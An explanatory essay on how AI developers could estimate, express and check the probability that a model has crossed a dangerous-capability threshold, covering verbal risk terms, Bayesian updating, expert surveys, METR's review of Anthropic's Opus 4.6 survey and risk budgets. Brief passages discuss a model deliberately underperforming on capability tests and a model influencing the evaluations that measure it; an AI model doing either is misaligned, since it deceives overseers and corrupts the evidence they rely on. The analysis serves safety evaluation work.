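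Readers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the panel intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. Putting numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the panel's definitions and to each other, whatever their views.

*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu et al., 2014) then repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group could look up the numerical ranges in a table, and the other saw them in the sentences. Results were much the same everywhere, with readings closer to 50% than the IPCC intended and less error when the numbers were in the sentence. So if a developer defines "very low" only in an appendix, many readers will probably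 still misjudge it.

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) measured decisions, whereas those experiments measured understanding. In three experiments, students ran an imaginary road-maintenance company and decided each night whether to pay for salt. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night brought a $6,000 penalty, so the break-even probability of freezing was 1/6, or about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature. Some also saw the probability of freezing, and some received advice comparable to a yes-or-no warning.

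Students who saw the probability made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature. They salted the roads more often when they should have and wasted less salt. They also trusted the forecast more. When the experimenters made the forecasts less accurate, students who saw only the temperature became reluctant to act, but seeing the probability reduced that reluctance. The right choice was often to salt roads that probably wouldn't freeze, so the results suggest that people can use low probabilities.

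Expertise doesn't remove the ambiguity, even though safety officers and regulators, unlike these volunteers, know the subject, have time, and can ask a colleague what "low" means. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recounts that he and his colleagues approved a 1951 assessment that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". He had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the others what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. These professionals had agreed on the sentence together, so it seems likely that members of a safety board would also differ.

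The finding about better decisions applies less well to AI safety. The students received sound probabilities and made the same simple choice night after night, with known consequences. A safety officer may face a decision only once, with disputed consequences and a probability from someone who has no track record. The experiment shows that ordinary people can use a good probability, but it provides little evidence about how officials would use a poor one.

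The climate studies also did not test events as improbable as the catastrophes that Anthropic rates. If readers similarly interpret "very low" as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, they might think a one-in-10,000 risk is several percent. They would then overestimate the danger, whereas critics of verbal ratings usually worry that soothing words make people underestimate it.

### The case for using words

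The main argument for verbal ratings is that numbers imply more knowledge than anyone has. In a passage on automated research that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic wrote in August that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that the company has no consensus on a specific likelihood. It called the most serious effects "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all the work of research. If its experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 60%, a published figure of 20% would misrepresent most of them, while "plausible" would at least not imply that they had agreed.

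Verbal ratings are also less likely to be misused. A journalist can put "1 in 50" in a headline without mentioning the decade it covers, the conditions it assumes or the lower end of the range. A rival developer can then say its own risk is 1 in 100, even though it defined the catastrophe differently. Readers can't calculate with "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", so they have more reason to look at the argument behind it.

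The first argument is strong against a single number but much weaker against a range. A range such as "between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50" shows how uncertain the estimate is, whereas "very low" could also describe a tiny risk that scientists have measured very accurately. Anthropic's phrase "with substantial uncertainty" conveys some of this, but it could describe a twofold range or a 400-fold one.

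Verbal ratings don't prevent misuse very well either. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic "raised the number" for misalignment, although Anthropic had published no number. Readers who want a figure will supply their own, and Budescu and colleagues found that this figure depends partly on the reader's politics. A company can also benefit from the vagueness. If a catastrophe followed a rating of "low", the company could say that low-probability events sometimes happen, and it could say the same after several catastrophes.

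### Words with published ranges

One compromise is to keep the words and tie each to a published range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this, as do US intelligence agencies, whose scale defines "unlikely" as 20–45%. A 2024 proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, called for similar standard terms in AI. A shared scale would let readers compare one developer's "low" with another's and would stop a developer from changing what its words mean between assessments. Developers would have to agree on the ranges, because existing scales differ. For example, a 5% chance can be "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but is too low to count as "unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale.

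The climate panel's scale would suit threshold probabilities reasonably well, because many of those lie between a few percent and 90%. It would be nearly useless for catastrophes, because its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1%. Risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000 would get the same label.

On a scale for catastrophes, each level needs to be a multiple of the one below it. For example, "very low" could mean an annual probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, "low" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and "medium" between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Anthropic's range for novel weapons, converted to an annual probability, is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. On this scale, the company would have had to write "anywhere from below very low to medium", which is awkward but much more informative than "highly unlikely".

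Published ranges reduce the uncertainty about a chain of steps but don't remove it. If "unlikely" means 20–45%, the probability that three unlikely steps all happen is between 0.8% and about 9%, so a reader can rule out a figure like 0.01%. The developer could narrow the range further by stating a probability for the whole chain.

A safety board that should act above 1.25% learns too little from "very unlikely" if the term covers everything from 0 to 10%. The developer could instead place the boundaries between terms where its own actions change. In the three-action example, one term would cover probabilities below 1.25%, a second those from 1.25% to 50%, and a third anything higher, so each term would correspond to one action. But a ministry with a break-even probability of 20% would still need the number, and rounding to any such scale loses some of a good forecaster's accuracy.

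Estimates near a boundary would still cause arguments. A change from 9% to 11% would change the word, while a change from 11% to 32% might not, and staff who wanted the milder word would have a reason to lower their estimate by two points. Printing the estimate beside the word would make both problems easier to see. Even without that, a fixed boundary would have helped Anthropic's senior staff in August. If "low" had begun at 1 in 10,000 a year, they could have argued about whether the risk was above that figure.

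## How a threshold probability could be estimated and checked

A developer can get a threshold probability by updating an initial estimate with test results, by asking experts, or by building a model that splits the capability into parts. All of these methods mix measurements with assumptions, and the assumptions often matter more. (They also work only if the threshold is precise enough that a trial could settle the question in principle.)

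### Updating on test results

Bayesian updating, the method behind the earlier calculations with odds, starts with a prior, which is the probability before the test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is above the threshold. She runs a proxy evaluation that 90% of models above the threshold and 40% of models below it would pass. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would be above the threshold, and 18 of those would pass. Of the 80 below it, 32 would pass. So 18 of the 50 models that pass are above the threshold, and a pass raises the probability to 36%. Only 2 of the 50 models that fail are above it, so a failure lowers the probability to 4%.

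If every model passes a test, a pass doesn't change the probability that a model is above the threshold. All 100 models would pass, 20 of them would be above the threshold, and the probability would stay at 20%. A test that nearly all models pass is almost as uninformative. If 99% of models above the threshold pass and 95% of those below it do too, a pass raises the probability only to 21%. This is why Anthropic learned so little from its automated research tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which it said it would probably stop reporting.

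The evaluator measures only whether the model passes. She assumes the prior and both pass rates, and a different prior can change the answer a great deal:

| Prior | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 50% | 69% | 14% |

The 40% pass rate is easier to estimate, because testers can run the evaluation on older models that almost everyone agrees are below the threshold. To estimate the 90% rate, they need models above it, and they now have a few candidates, such as GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity and Claude Mythos 5.1 for CB-1. But the developers relied partly on similar tests to find that these models were above the threshold, so the reasoning is somewhat circular.

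A system far above the threshold is also more likely to pass than one just above it. In Bova and colleagues' model, if tests are equally sensitive at every level of ability, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of detecting that a system exceeds the threshold by a distance *d* is 1 − e^(−*kd*). With *k* = 2, that is 18% for a system 0.1 units above the threshold and 86% for one a full unit above it. The model also assumes that tests never make a system look more capable than it is, so a system below the threshold always fails. A failure would then lower a 20% prior to 3% if the concern is a system one unit above the threshold, but only to 17% if the concern is a system 0.1 units above it. A failure is therefore least informative for systems near the threshold, which are the ones developers are usually arguing about.

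Several tests together can be much more informative than one if they measure different things. If the evaluator's model passes a second test with the same pass rates as the first, and the results are independent, the probability rises from 36% to 56%, but it stays at 36% if the second test is just the first one reworded. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that new evidence for a claim adds the most support when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim were also true. Two multiple-choice tests about virology are probably closer to a reworded test than to an independent one.

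### Asking experts

Someone has to estimate the prior and the pass rate of dangerous models by judgement, since nobody can measure either. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such estimates while limiting overconfidence and the influence of the most vocal participants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Experts first make their estimates independently, then discuss them as a group and revise them privately. The organisers then pool the revised estimates.

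For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident she is that the true value lies in that range. Murray and colleagues also provide calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant danger, and there aren't many such people.

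The pooling method can affect the decision. If five experts estimate the threshold probability at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the average is 27% and the median is 20%. A precaution with a break-even probability of 25% would then be worth taking if the organisers use the average, but not if they use the median. They should therefore choose the pooling rule before they see the answers, and ideally publish the individual estimates.

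The procedure measures what experts believe, so a developer who uses the result as a threshold probability has to assume that those beliefs follow the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, warns that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate on. Discussing their estimates can correct experts' misunderstandings but can't replace an experiment that hasn't been run.

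### The Claude Opus 4.6 staff survey

Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which was much simpler than a structured elicitation. The company asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act). Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the models, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

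Anthropic did not decide in advance how many yes answers would stop it from ruling out that a model was above the threshold. It broadly expected that a model above the threshold would get many yes answers, from most or all parts of the company.

Eleven people answered that a replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its published result was that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

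Staff comments supported the verdict that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. People praised the model's "raw power" but said it lacked taste, had trouble revising its plans and lost track of context in large codebases. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It then used the survey in its February Risk Report as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

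METR reviewed that part of the Risk Report, with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. It considered the answer options a significant problem because the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR also doubted that the respondents were calibrated, because its own trials with software developers had shown how badly people can judge AI's effect on their work.

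METR rated several other problems as minor. The sample was small, with only sixteen responses. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input to the decision on ruling the next safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and they might have felt more pressure in a direct message than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that strong pressure occurred, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Mowshowitz quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and professional and social pressure.

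METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one without an answer. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but dropped the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The answers give very little information about the threshold probability. If "likely" and "already possible" both mean at least 50%, the average probability behind the original 16 answers could be from 16% to 66%. After the follow-up, the average for the remaining 15 could be from 0% to 50%. In the earlier example with three actions, safeguards were worth using above 1.25%, so this survey could not have shown whether to use them, even if every respondent had been perfectly calibrated.

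The follow-up also differs from the revision step in IDEA, where everyone discusses the estimates and may change their own. Asking five people to explain inconsistent answers was reasonable, but if some of the 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. Correcting only the high answers could lower the result but not raise it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any credible account, after months of public use, of the model automating a key field. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. It also noted that ruling out full automation is not enough, because AI might dramatically speed up research that people still direct. No survey of this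 kind could fill that gap in the argument.

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an extra option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. Letting respondents choose any percentage would have taken almost no extra effort and would have produced a rough set of threshold probabilities.

### Bayesian networks and risk models

An expert who is unsure about a whole capability may be more confident about its parts. A Bayesian network is a diagram of those parts, in which each node is a variable with several possible states and each arrow shows that one variable influences another. In an example from Jackson and colleagues' paper on cyber thresholds, one node is the quality of the malicious code an AI system writes, and one of its states is "expert-level". The modellers give each starting node a prior and each later node a table of probabilities that depend on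 the nodes feeding into it. When a new test result arrives, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

Jackson and colleagues would fill the nodes with test results, historical data and expert opinion. They suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small imaginary sample, and making that sample larger when the expert is more confident. As real observations accumulate, they can outweigh the opinion. This is a sensible way to combine sources, but an overconfident expert will have too much influence until there is a lot of real data.

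Murray and colleagues connect such a model to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that solves that task and all easier ones at least nine times out of ten but usually fails harder ones. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain type of malware.

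Suppose the experts answer 20% for a medium task and 40% for a hard one. If a real AI model's limit is halfway between the two, the estimate for that step is about 30%. The modellers represent the experts' uncertainty with a curve around each estimate and draw thousands of random values from the curves. If the developer has set its threshold at a 50% chance of success, the share of draws above 50% is the threshold probability. (Murray and colleagues go on to estimate the damage from attacks.)

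The benchmark score is the only part of this that anyone has measured. The modellers assume that the benchmark tests the right skill, that an AI model which solves a hard task can also solve the easier ones, and that the experts' answers describe real attackers. They often also assume that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues write in their workshop paper that this is rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modelling these connections properly quickly becomes harder as parameters are added, because five parameters have 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters have 45.

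The most important connection between the tests may be a weakness they all share, such as poor prompting or a model that deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a weakness to have more influence than any other parameter once modellers include it.

For example, with the earlier pass rates and the same starting probability of 20%, five failed tests lower the probability to about 0.003% if the tests are independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a model above the threshold would hide its ability on every test, and so fail as often as a weaker model. The same five failures then lower the probability only to 2.4%, and further failures would not bring it much lower. That is still above the 1.25% at which safeguards were worth using. To lower it much further, the developer would have to study whether models underperform on purpose.

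Different groups can build separate models and compare the results. Agreement between models with different assumptions is somewhat reassuring, though less so if they all rely on the same benchmark or the same few experts. If the results differ, the modellers at least learn which assumption to investigate.

### Language models as experts

Human experts are scarce, so researchers have tried using AI in their place. Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce thousands of estimates this way. It used a single round because a second had not significantly changed the quality, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

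The simulated experts did reasonably well on several checks. Their estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled. Estimates based on two benchmarks that test similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Their trends and reasoning closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. However, when estimating the harm from an AI model that had mastered one hacking benchmark, they were substantially more sceptical than people about how useful the model would be.

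Most of these checks test consistency, and an estimator can give consistent answers that are wrong. Five versions of one language model share its training and probably many of its mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people.

Barrett and colleagues compared their simulated panel with real outcomes. They assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The copies estimated the probabilities of 100 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website, in up to five rounds. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, and it was more often wrong when its members disagreed. This is encouraging, but results on questions about politics and business are weak evidence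 of whether the panel can judge a novice's chances in a laboratory.

Another difficulty arises when a developer's own model does the estimating. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the tests of Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6. A model that helped to set its own threshold probability would raise the same concern.

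### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a type of safety case meant to show that a model cannot cause a certain harm, which makes it essentially a detailed case for a rule-out. Barrett and colleagues studied an inability argument about cyberattacks and asked how confident a reader should be in its conclusion.

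They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. Multiplying the probabilities gives this result, assuming the components are independent. Adding up the doubts also gives it, since seven doubts of 0.7% make 4.9%. If the reader were 90% confident in each component, multiplying would give 48% for the whole fragment and adding the doubts would give 30%.

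Some components look far below 99.3%. One claim in the fragment is that the developer would take the model offline within a day of learning it was no longer safe. Judging that claim requires predicting whether executives would do something very expensive. The simulated panel gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. The authors expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most such objections.

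Low confidence in an argument is different from a high threshold probability, as METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion illustrates. So 48% confidence in an inability argument does not mean there is a 52% chance that the model has the capability. To estimate the probability that it does, someone would also have to estimate how likely the capability is if the argument fails.

A developer can strengthen its case by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1%. The developer can also replace the claim that a model poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of a specified harm is below some figure, and then support that figure directly.

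Barrett and colleagues also recommend measuring how much the evidence has changed a belief. If a developer's threshold probability was 20% before testing and 4% afterward, the tests were informative. If it was already 4%, the tests contributed nothing, and the final figure is just the developer's prior. A developer that publishes a threshold probability should therefore publish its prior too.

### Scoring probabilities after the fact

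The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is a common way to score forecasts. For each forecast, the scorer takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average of those squares, so lower is better. In this invented example, a developer gave probabilities for four models and later learned the truth:

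| Model | Stated probability | Above the threshold? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| B | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| C | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| D | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The Brier score is 0.42/4, or 0.105. Suppose the developer had instead announced a crossing only when its estimate was above 50%, and the scorer counted each verdict as 0% or 100%. The developer would have been wrong about Model C and scored 0.25, the same as someone who said 50% every time.

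Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a developer believes the chance is 20%, stating 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating a more comforting 5% gives a worse score of about 0.18. Forecasters also score better by telling cases apart. Someone who gave all four models 50% would be perfectly calibrated in this example, since half of them were above the threshold, but those forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose between the models.

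Nobody can fill in the third column for real threshold probabilities. The reference trial for a biological weapon is hypothetical, and a model that never contributes to an attack may have lacked the ability, had good safeguards or never been used by a capable attacker. Developers also rewrite thresholds, so an old probability may refer to an event nobody tracks any more.

Even if every question had an answer, there would be too few answers to check a developer's probabilities reliably. Suppose a developer gives each of 20 models a 10% chance of being above the threshold, when the true rate is 20%. About 63% of the time, four or fewer of the models will turn out to be above it. If the true rate were 10%, this would happen 96% of the time, so the record would usually give outsiders no good reason to suspect that the developer's estimate was half the true rate.

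That calculation assumes that the errors in the 20 forecasts are independent. But the same staff use much the same tests on one model after another. If a proxy evaluation leaves out the skill that matters most, all 20 probabilities may be too low for the same reason, and the record is then closer to evidence from one forecast than from 20.

### Forecasts that someone can check

Developers could build a forecasting record on related questions whose answers will become known. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions of the results of cybersecurity uplift studies before the studies take place. A biology team could do the same for a wet-lab trial by stating, for example, a 30% chance that novices with the model will succeed at least twice as often as those without it. The result would be known within months, and a team that forecast many such results would soon have enough data for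 an informative Brier score.

Anthropic's staff survey was already close to a forecast of this kind, because it asked about the next three months. If participants had given percentages, Anthropic could have checked them in May against whether anyone had turned Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement.

Estimates can also be checked against real attacks. One of Murray and colleagues' models predicts a rise in a certain type of ransomware attack, large enough for security firms to notice, once AI models master a particular benchmark. In their cyber-threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest giving a network only the data from before a known incident and seeing whether it predicts what happened. These comparisons are hard to interpret because reports of damage vary widely between sources, defences change at the same time as AI models, and attacks without any AI, which are needed as a baseline,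 are becoming harder to identify.

Developers can also test the reviewers. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. This is a very small test, with one reviewer and three errors, but a developer could easily repeat it with its own safety board.

A team can forecast these substitutes well and still give a poor threshold probability, because the forecast of a trial result is only part of the estimate. Suppose a team gives a 30% chance of a positive trial. It thinks the model has a 60% chance of being above the threshold if the trial is positive and a 5% chance if it is negative. The threshold probability is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 22%. The team's record of past forecasts can show whether to trust its 30%. The 60% and the 5% depend on how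 well the trial represents the real danger, and critics can check them only by examining the team's reasons.

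## How threshold probabilities could feed a risk budget

A model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe depends on whether it has a dangerous capability, who would misuse that capability and how well the safeguards work. A developer that gives its model a 22% chance of being above a capability threshold has estimated only the first of these. If it estimates the others too, it can compare the resulting risk with its risk threshold, the limit on the harm it will accept. It can also count that risk against a risk budget, a fixed total of accepted risk over a period, divided among models, threats and activities.

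### From capability to harm

The calculation adds up two possibilities, that the model is above the threshold ("capable") and that it isn't:

P(harm) = P(capable) × P(harm if capable, given safeguards) + P(not capable) × P(harm if not capable)

P(capable) is the threshold probability. The second product covers the harm that can occur even if the model is below the threshold, since the model may still give some help and some attackers need none. Murray and colleagues quote a shorter formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that the misuse causes harm. This formula includes only the first product, so it understates the total unless the harm without the capability is negligible.

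Suppose a developer will accept a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. The developer estimates that chance at 2% if the model has the dangerous capability and no safeguards, and at zero if it lacks the capability. If the threshold probability, meaning the probability that the model has the capability, is 20%, the yearly risk without safeguards is 0.2 × 2%, or 0.4%, which is four times the budget. Safeguards that remove 90% of the risk reduce it to 0.04%, which is within the budget.

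| Threshold probability | Yearly risk without safeguards | Yearly risk with safeguards that remove 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 2% | 0.2% |

The risk budget sets *r*, the cut-off for ruling a capability out, which developers have so far left unstated. Here *r* is 5%. A developer that rules the capability out with 95% confidence and releases the model without safeguards has used the whole 0.1% budget, although "we ruled it out" suggests that no risk remains.

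Safeguards don't always bring the risk within the budget either. If the model is certainly above the threshold, safeguards that remove 90% of the risk leave 0.2%, which is twice the limit. They would have to remove 95% to meet it. A developer that promises only "the safeguards for this threshold" could therefore keep its promise and still exceed its budget.

The safeguards may also fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone publishes a reliable way around them, and that they would then remove none of the risk. This lowers the average share of risk they remove from 90% to 81%, and raises the risk at a threshold probability of 20% from 0.04% to 0.076%. That is still within the budget, but it leaves little room for risk from anything else the developer does.

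Unlike break-even probabilities, these limits ignore the downsides of a precaution. If safeguards cost almost nothing, they would be worth using at a threshold probability of 1%, although the budget would allow the developer to release the model without them. Even if withholding a model would greatly harm the public, the budget would require it when nothing else could bring the risk below 0.1%. A developer that uses both rules would treat the budget as a ceiling and use the break-even probability to decide what to do below it.

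### Several rule-outs at once

A developer usually relies on many rule-outs at once. If it makes ten, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 5%.

How shared errors affect the risk of a catastrophe depends on whether each capable model adds a danger of its own. The table continues the example with ten models, none of which has safeguards.

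| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one rule-out is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Yearly risk if every capable model adds its own 2% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Yearly risk if attackers need only one capable model | 0.8% | 0.1% |

When every model adds its own danger, shared errors barely change the total risk, because the developer is wrong less often but, when it is wrong, is wrong about all ten models at once. In that case, the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 18%. Shared errors substantially reduce the total risk only when a second capable model gives attackers nothing they didn't already have.

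One developer's models are often close to that second case. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic assessed its activities as a whole, including models it used only internally. It kept Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 3 and other older models under its weaker ASL-2 safeguards because it judged them less capable. If one of a developer's models is the strongest in every relevant way, the chance that any of them is above the threshold equals the chance that the strongest one is. The 40% figure fits better when the ten rule-outs concern different threats or come from different companies with different tests.

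Where the risks do add up, each rule-out has to be much stronger. To keep the total risk from ten rule-outs within 0.1%, the developer could allow 0.01% for each, which requires 99.5% confidence. In the earlier example of five failed tests, a 10% chance that a capable model was hiding its ability left a threshold probability of 2.4%, or 97.6% confidence, which would fall short. So a developer might have a good case for each rule-out and still exceed its budget for total risk.

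### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. This is a compromise, since they also considered having developers drop capability thresholds and decide by the risk itself, as the formula might suggest. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points.

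To derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, a company maps the ways an ability could lead to harm and estimates the risk at several levels of ability. The threshold is the level at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company also works out which safeguards would bring the risk back below the limit and assigns them to that threshold.

The main argument for starting with risk is that an ability can be harmless if nobody dangerous has access to it, or if society has good defences. Risk thresholds also let a company compare threats. A company that sets its biology and cybersecurity thresholds by intuition might accept ten times as much risk in one as in the other without noticing. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

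Koessler and colleagues did not want companies to decide by risk estimates alone. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. To reduce that temptation, a company could have different assessors estimate different stages of an attack. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically.

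Their argument assumed that model evaluation results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. That assumption has become harder to defend in biology, where Anthropic has struggled to say whether its models have crossed a threshold. The recommendation still seems right, though, because a risk estimate includes all the doubt about the model's ability and adds doubt about attackers and safeguards. A developer could also combine the two approaches by keeping the capability threshold and using the budget to decide how high the threshold probability can go before safeguards are required. In the example, the developer would promise to apply them whenever that probability exceeded 5%.

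Later work has mostly developed the second step of the recommendation. Murray and colleagues turned it into a six-step procedure, from choosing attack scenarios to estimating yearly damage. Jackson and colleagues propose using the probability from their Bayesian network for cyber threats to trigger a pause or an audit.

Companies' terms can be misleading. One safety framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed defines its "risk thresholds" by how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. This definition leaves out the likelihood of harm, so these are capability thresholds in the usual sense.

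### An estimate for cybersecurity

Anterola and colleagues made the fullest attempt to apply the recommendation. They measure risk as expected damage per year instead of the probability of a catastrophe. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a success. They calculate this with and without AI, then add up the differences across all types of attack to get the harm from AI.

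They applied the method to Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed the 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. They estimated that public access to a model with its abilities would add about $68 billion of damage a year, roughly 14% of the $500 billion they estimated for cybercrime without AI. They compared the added damage with $1 billion, the amount of property damage at which SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, counts a single incident as catastrophic. To keep the added yearly damage below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with public release.

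The authors chose most of the inputs themselves and describe the result as a first pass. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from ordinary crimes such as phishing. Defenders can use AI against these crimes too, but the calculation ignores defence. If defenders cancelled three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. If damage without AI were $100 billion a year, the bottom of the authors' range, the total would fall further, to about $6 billion. It stays above $1 billion in every case, which is the only result the authors claim strongly.

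That claim is less impressive than it sounds, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion. A chatbot that made scam emails slightly more convincing could exceed it. The law's $1 billion figure also applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate covers a year of mostly small crimes. The authors acknowledge this mismatch and treat $1 billion as a rough reference point. Their work still shows that a calculation with very uncertain inputs can sometimes settle a question, as long as the resulting estimate is far from the limit.

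Anterola and colleagues could treat the model's ability as known because the model had completed the test. A developer that was unsure would multiply the damage estimate by its threshold probability. With a 20% chance that a model had the same ability, and no added harm if it didn't, the expected damage from public access would be about $14 billion a year.

### Estimates for biology

The same method did not produce a usable limit for biological weapons. Researchers can check estimates about cyberattacks against reports of real breaches, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. They therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate the number of attempts, their chance of success and the number of casualties. Anterola and colleagues also found no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted across the industry and broad enough to cover the whole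 process.

Other researchers have nevertheless estimated the formula's terms. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes deliberately. He defines the capability threshold through a trial much like the reference trial described earlier. An AI model crosses the threshold if its help enables an additional 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if experts rate the attack plans it helps to write as satisfactory. He then combines case studies, comparisons with other crimes and expert opinion in a risk model with six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the number of deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave their own figures.

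In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for scenarios in which AI had reached various levels of ability. In one, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and in another, it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus.

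| Who estimated | Scenario | Yearly risk without the AI ability | Yearly risk with it | Yearly risk with it and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | AI crosses his threshold | 0.15% | 1.0% | – |
| Righetti's reviewers | AI crosses his threshold | 0.1% | 0.6% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | AI matches top virologists | 0.3% | 1.5% | – |
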